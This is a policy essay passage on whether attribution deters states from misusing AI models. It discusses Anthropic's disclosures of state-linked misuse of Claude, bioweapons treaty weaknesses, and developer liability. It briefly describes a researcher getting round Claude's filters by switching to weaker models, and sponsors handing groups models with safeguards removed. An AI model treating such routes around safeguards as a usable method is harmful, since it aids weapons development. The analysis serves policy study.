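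The criticism doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong. A developer can see requests, payments and working hours that nobody else can, and publishing some of this evidence would help the hackers. But Anthropic also had an interest in its account of the attack. Its safeguards had failed, and a failure against a hostile state is easier to forgive than one against an amateur. The company also argued that the attack showed why defenders need Claude. If courts start to hold developers liable for misuse, developers will have more reason to blame a state.

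Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days, notified victims and told the authorities. As far as anyone has reported, no government brought charges or imposed sanctions, and the hackers kept whatever they had stolen.

Anthropic's disclosures have improved since then. In September 2026 it described a Russian-speaking operator who had used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments. This time it published indicators and tied the case to earlier public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had described the same method of theft two months earlier. Outsiders can check an attribution like this, so a government could cite it when imposing sanctions without revealing its own sources.

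### Biological weapons and the fear of being traced

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its nearly 190 member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Members can send one another yearly declarations, which nobody checks, and complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Negotiations on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Verification would be hard in any case, because vaccine research uses the same equipment and often the same experiments.

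The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons program. Most of the thousands of scientists in its Biopreparat organisation thought they were doing basic or defensive research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and President Boris Yeltsin finally admitted the truth in 1992.

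A state might nevertheless avoid arming terrorists because it feared the consequences if someone traced the weapon back to it. The best-known version of this argument concerns nuclear weapons. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2013) reasoned that a leader who didn't fear retaliation could launch the weapon himself, so giving it to terrorists makes sense only if he expects to stay anonymous.

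To test that expectation, they looked at how often investigators identified the group behind conventional attacks. Investigators did so in about three-quarters of the attacks that killed 100 or more people, and in 36 of the 37 attacks that killed at least 10 people on the territory of the United States or a major ally. With so few cases, the true rate for that second set could plausibly be as low as 86 percent, which is still high. Once the group is known, it is easy to identify the sponsor, because most groups have only one or two. Among the states that sponsor terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

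A reader of Lieber and Press's summary, *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), suggested that a government might blame a rogue unit of its own security forces. Press replied by imagining an Iranian adviser proposing this plan to the Supreme Leader. He predicted that the adviser would be hanged, since no leader would rely on his enemies to spare his country. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, objected to extrapolating from conventional attacks to nuclear ones. Lieber and Press answer that investigators would try harder after a nuclear attack, which is certainly true, but a sponsor would also try much harder to hide.

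### Whether AI weakens the argument

Lieber and Press's reasoning applies less well to a pathogen made with an AI model's help, because many more suspects could have made it. Suppose investigators consider every suspect equally likely at first, then find evidence that is 50 times more likely if the real sponsor was responsible than if any other suspect was. With one other capable suspect, they can be 98 percent sure who did it. If AI raises the number of others to 20, they can be only 71 percent sure, and a president who would go to war at 98 percent certainty may well hesitate. An outbreak may also be natural. Anthropic noted that a deliberate release of the chikungunya virus would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak, a problem that doesn't arise with a nuclear explosion.

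A sponsor also has less to hand over, since it could give a group a model with the safeguards removed instead of a weapon. A model has no isotopes that could reveal its origin, and the group might have found the same model elsewhere. The sponsor could even post the model anonymously for strangers to use, which would leave no relationship to trace but give the sponsor no control over whom they attacked. The excuse that rogue individuals were responsible is also more believable when the attackers are two students with laptops than when the weapon is a stolen warhead.

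Still, a state has far more to lose than the attackers of the previous section, so even a small chance of punishment can deter it. A pathogen might also kill the state's own people, just as NotPetya damaged Russian companies. AI can make an attack easier to attribute if the attackers' use of a model was recorded. On balance, AI seems to weaken the argument considerably when a state gives covert help on a small scale, but much less when an attack would kill tens of thousands of Americans, because even modest suspicion would then be dangerous for the suspected state.

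### What developer liability can still do

Developer liability works against states mostly through denial, by giving companies a reason to make their weights harder to steal. A state that steals the weights can run the model without refusals or any record of its use. SB 1047 would have required protection even against well-resourced intruders. A theft that takes two years instead of two weeks helps defenders, even if developers would be right to argue that no company can keep out a determined intelligence service.

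It also gives companies a reason to detect covert use. In 2026 Anthropic found a researcher in a country it doesn't serve using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, which by the company's own estimate provided mostly clerical help. The researcher may have meant no harm, but the filters limited the help without anyone having to prove who was behind the request.

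Liability can't reach a state that has its own model. A Chinese military researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan, also ran a separate model on an internal network. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to build guided rockets had made simulation tools that worked without it before Anthropic banned the group's accounts. States can also copy models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic says it disrupted attempts by seven Chinese laboratories to extract Claude's capabilities. A developer that expected to be liable for the copies might guard against copying more carefully, but victims would struggle to prove that a copy got its dangerous abilities from the original.

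Against a state with its own model, other governments have only Nye's remaining mechanisms and diplomacy. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, Axios reported. The channel carries no threat, so by itself it adds little to deterrence. It would be most useful after an attack that seemed to come from China. Beijing could then disown the attackers and arrest them, as it did with some hackers in 2015, or refuse and look more guilty. The channel could also keep Washington from retaliating against the wrong country. North Korea has little trade to lose, so it has much less reason to want such a channel.
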